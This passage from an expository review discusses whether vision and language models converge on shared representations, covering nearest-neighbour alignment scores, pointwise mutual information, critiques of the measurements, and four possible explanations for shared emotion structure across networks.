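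Researchers can measure this agreement without matching any neurons. They give pictures to the vision model and their captions to the language model, then find each item's nearest neighbours within each model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Suppose the vision model's three nearest neighbours for a wedding photograph are another wedding, a banquet and a church service. If the language model's three are the other wedding, the banquet and a divorce hearing, the score for that item is 2/3. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 1 per cent.

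*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Huh and colleagues' explanation for the convergence. The similarity between two events in an ideal representation would equal their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If 20 per cent of photographs contain a smile, 2 per cent contain a birthday cake and 1.6 per cent contain both, the ratio is 0.016 / (0.2 × 0.02) = 4, and the PMI is log 4, or 1.39. A language model would learn the same value if captions mentioned smiles and cakes in the same proportions. But people may not mention that someone at a birthday party is smiling. If "smiling" appeared no more often in captions about birthday cakes than in others, the PMI in text would be zero. Convergence between vision and language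 models therefore depends on how fully people describe pictures.

### How strong is the convergence?

Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour score. Larger networks also have more layers and more numbers per layer, which can raise similarity scores by themselves. If researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, they choose from 144 pairs when each network has 12 layers, and from 2,304 when each has 48.

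*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it, some of the reported alignment may arise because larger models have more chance correlations, rather than because models converge on one reality.

Other researchers have defended a weaker form of the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still align better with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models could even align better than vision-language models trained to match the two. But they were still much less similar to each other than two vision models or two language models.

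The disagreement is also about what counts as alignment. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data rather than the models, so they do not expect larger models or more complicated maps to remove it. Vision-language models built from better-aligned networks made fewer errors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes vision and language models as agreeing approximately up to a rotation, which is a kind of linear map. These claims could both be true, because representations can agree approximately and still have a mismatch that persists.

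*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which networks trained on two different modalities should learn the same representation up to a rotation. The result applies to networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The conditions are that both modalities show the same world and that the paired views in each relate the same states of that world. Real captions do not meet these conditions because they leave out much of what a picture shows. When Conwell and colleagues replaced pictures with captions, they lost much of the information that predicts ratings of beauty.

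The same work suggests that the training objective affects how quickly models converge. Language models trained to predict the next token aligned less well with vision models than a text network with 109 million parameters did, although they were 660 times larger. So a language model's weak alignment with vision may partly reflect how it was trained rather than a limit on what text contains.

The general scores are weak evidence of whether networks represent emotions in the same way. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) notes that most evidence for the hypothesis is coarse. Two models could both represent wedding photographs as similar, yet one could place a guest's expression closer to fear and the other closer to surprise. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more encouraging because it reports that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions that people also make.

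*The Concept of Representation in ML* applies a further problem from philosophy to the hypothesis. If a network's state occurs with both joy and smiling, correlation can't determine whether the state represents joy, smiling or either one. This can remain unresolved even when two networks agree closely. The proposed remedy is to study what a network uses the state for, much as ablation and steering experiments do for emotion neurons.

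### Four explanations for shared emotion structure

Even where networks do arrange emotions alike, the convergence could have several causes. They predict different results:

| Explanation | Where the shared structure comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Expressions, situations and their consequences occur together, whoever records them | Networks trained only on pictures and networks trained only on text arrive at the same layout |
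| Human language | Captions, labels and printed words pass on people's emotion categories | Vision networks become more like text networks when they learn from captions |
| Training objective | Emotions help a network to predict what people write or how they describe pictures | With the same data, emotion structure depends on how useful emotions are for the task |
| Researchers' choices | The chosen emotion words and examples already have a particular layout | The layout changes with the examples, and different networks agree when given the same ones |

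The best evidence for the first explanation is that the activations of vision networks trained without captions or labels can predict people's valence ratings. But researchers fitted the predictions to human ratings, so the result does not show that these networks arrange emotions as language models do. Photographs are also a selective record, because people take more of them on happy occasions such as birthdays and smile for the camera. A network trained only on photographs could learn this pattern without captions.

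To isolate the effect of language, researchers need networks that differ only in whether they were trained with captions. The SLIP models come close, and their results suggest that language helps networks predict people's ratings but is not the only source of that ability. The results do not show whether captions produce a particular layout or single emotion neurons.

The face-recognition networks studied by Diniz and Schwartz retained more information about gender than about smiles, which is some evidence that the training objective influences what a network represents. A difference in training pictures can't explain this, because both results came from the same networks, but gender may be easier to detect. VGG-Face's advantage over VGG-16 at recognising expressions is harder to interpret, because the two networks differed in both their training pictures and their objectives. The exact form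 of the objective may matter less than what it rewards, since an earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict text, had similar features to the later one.

The layouts that Xing and colleagues found depended more on the source of the examples than on the model, so researchers' choices matter. But the choice of examples can't fully explain the layouts, because a rotation between stories and images fitted on five emotions usually carried over to the sixth.

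The matching method used for Rosetta neurons could reduce this problem because it does not require a list of concepts. Researchers could find the neurons that recur across networks, then check whether any respond to emotions. They could extend the method to compare vision and language models by correlating a vision neuron's average activation for each photograph with a language neuron's average activation for the photograph's description.

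A direct test of the four explanations would compare a text-only model with a vision model trained without captions. The vision model would process photographs of emotional situations, and the text model would process descriptions that avoid emotion words. If a map between the two models, fitted on some emotions, predicted the positions of others, captions could not be the reason. Repeating the test with a vision model trained on the same pictures plus captions would show what language adds, and repeating it with other photographs would show how much the result depends on the examples. The main studies of emotion vectors across text and images do not provide this test, because they used models trained on both. *Nine Emotion Centroids* used separate networks and reports a match on valence, but any of the four explanations could produce that match.
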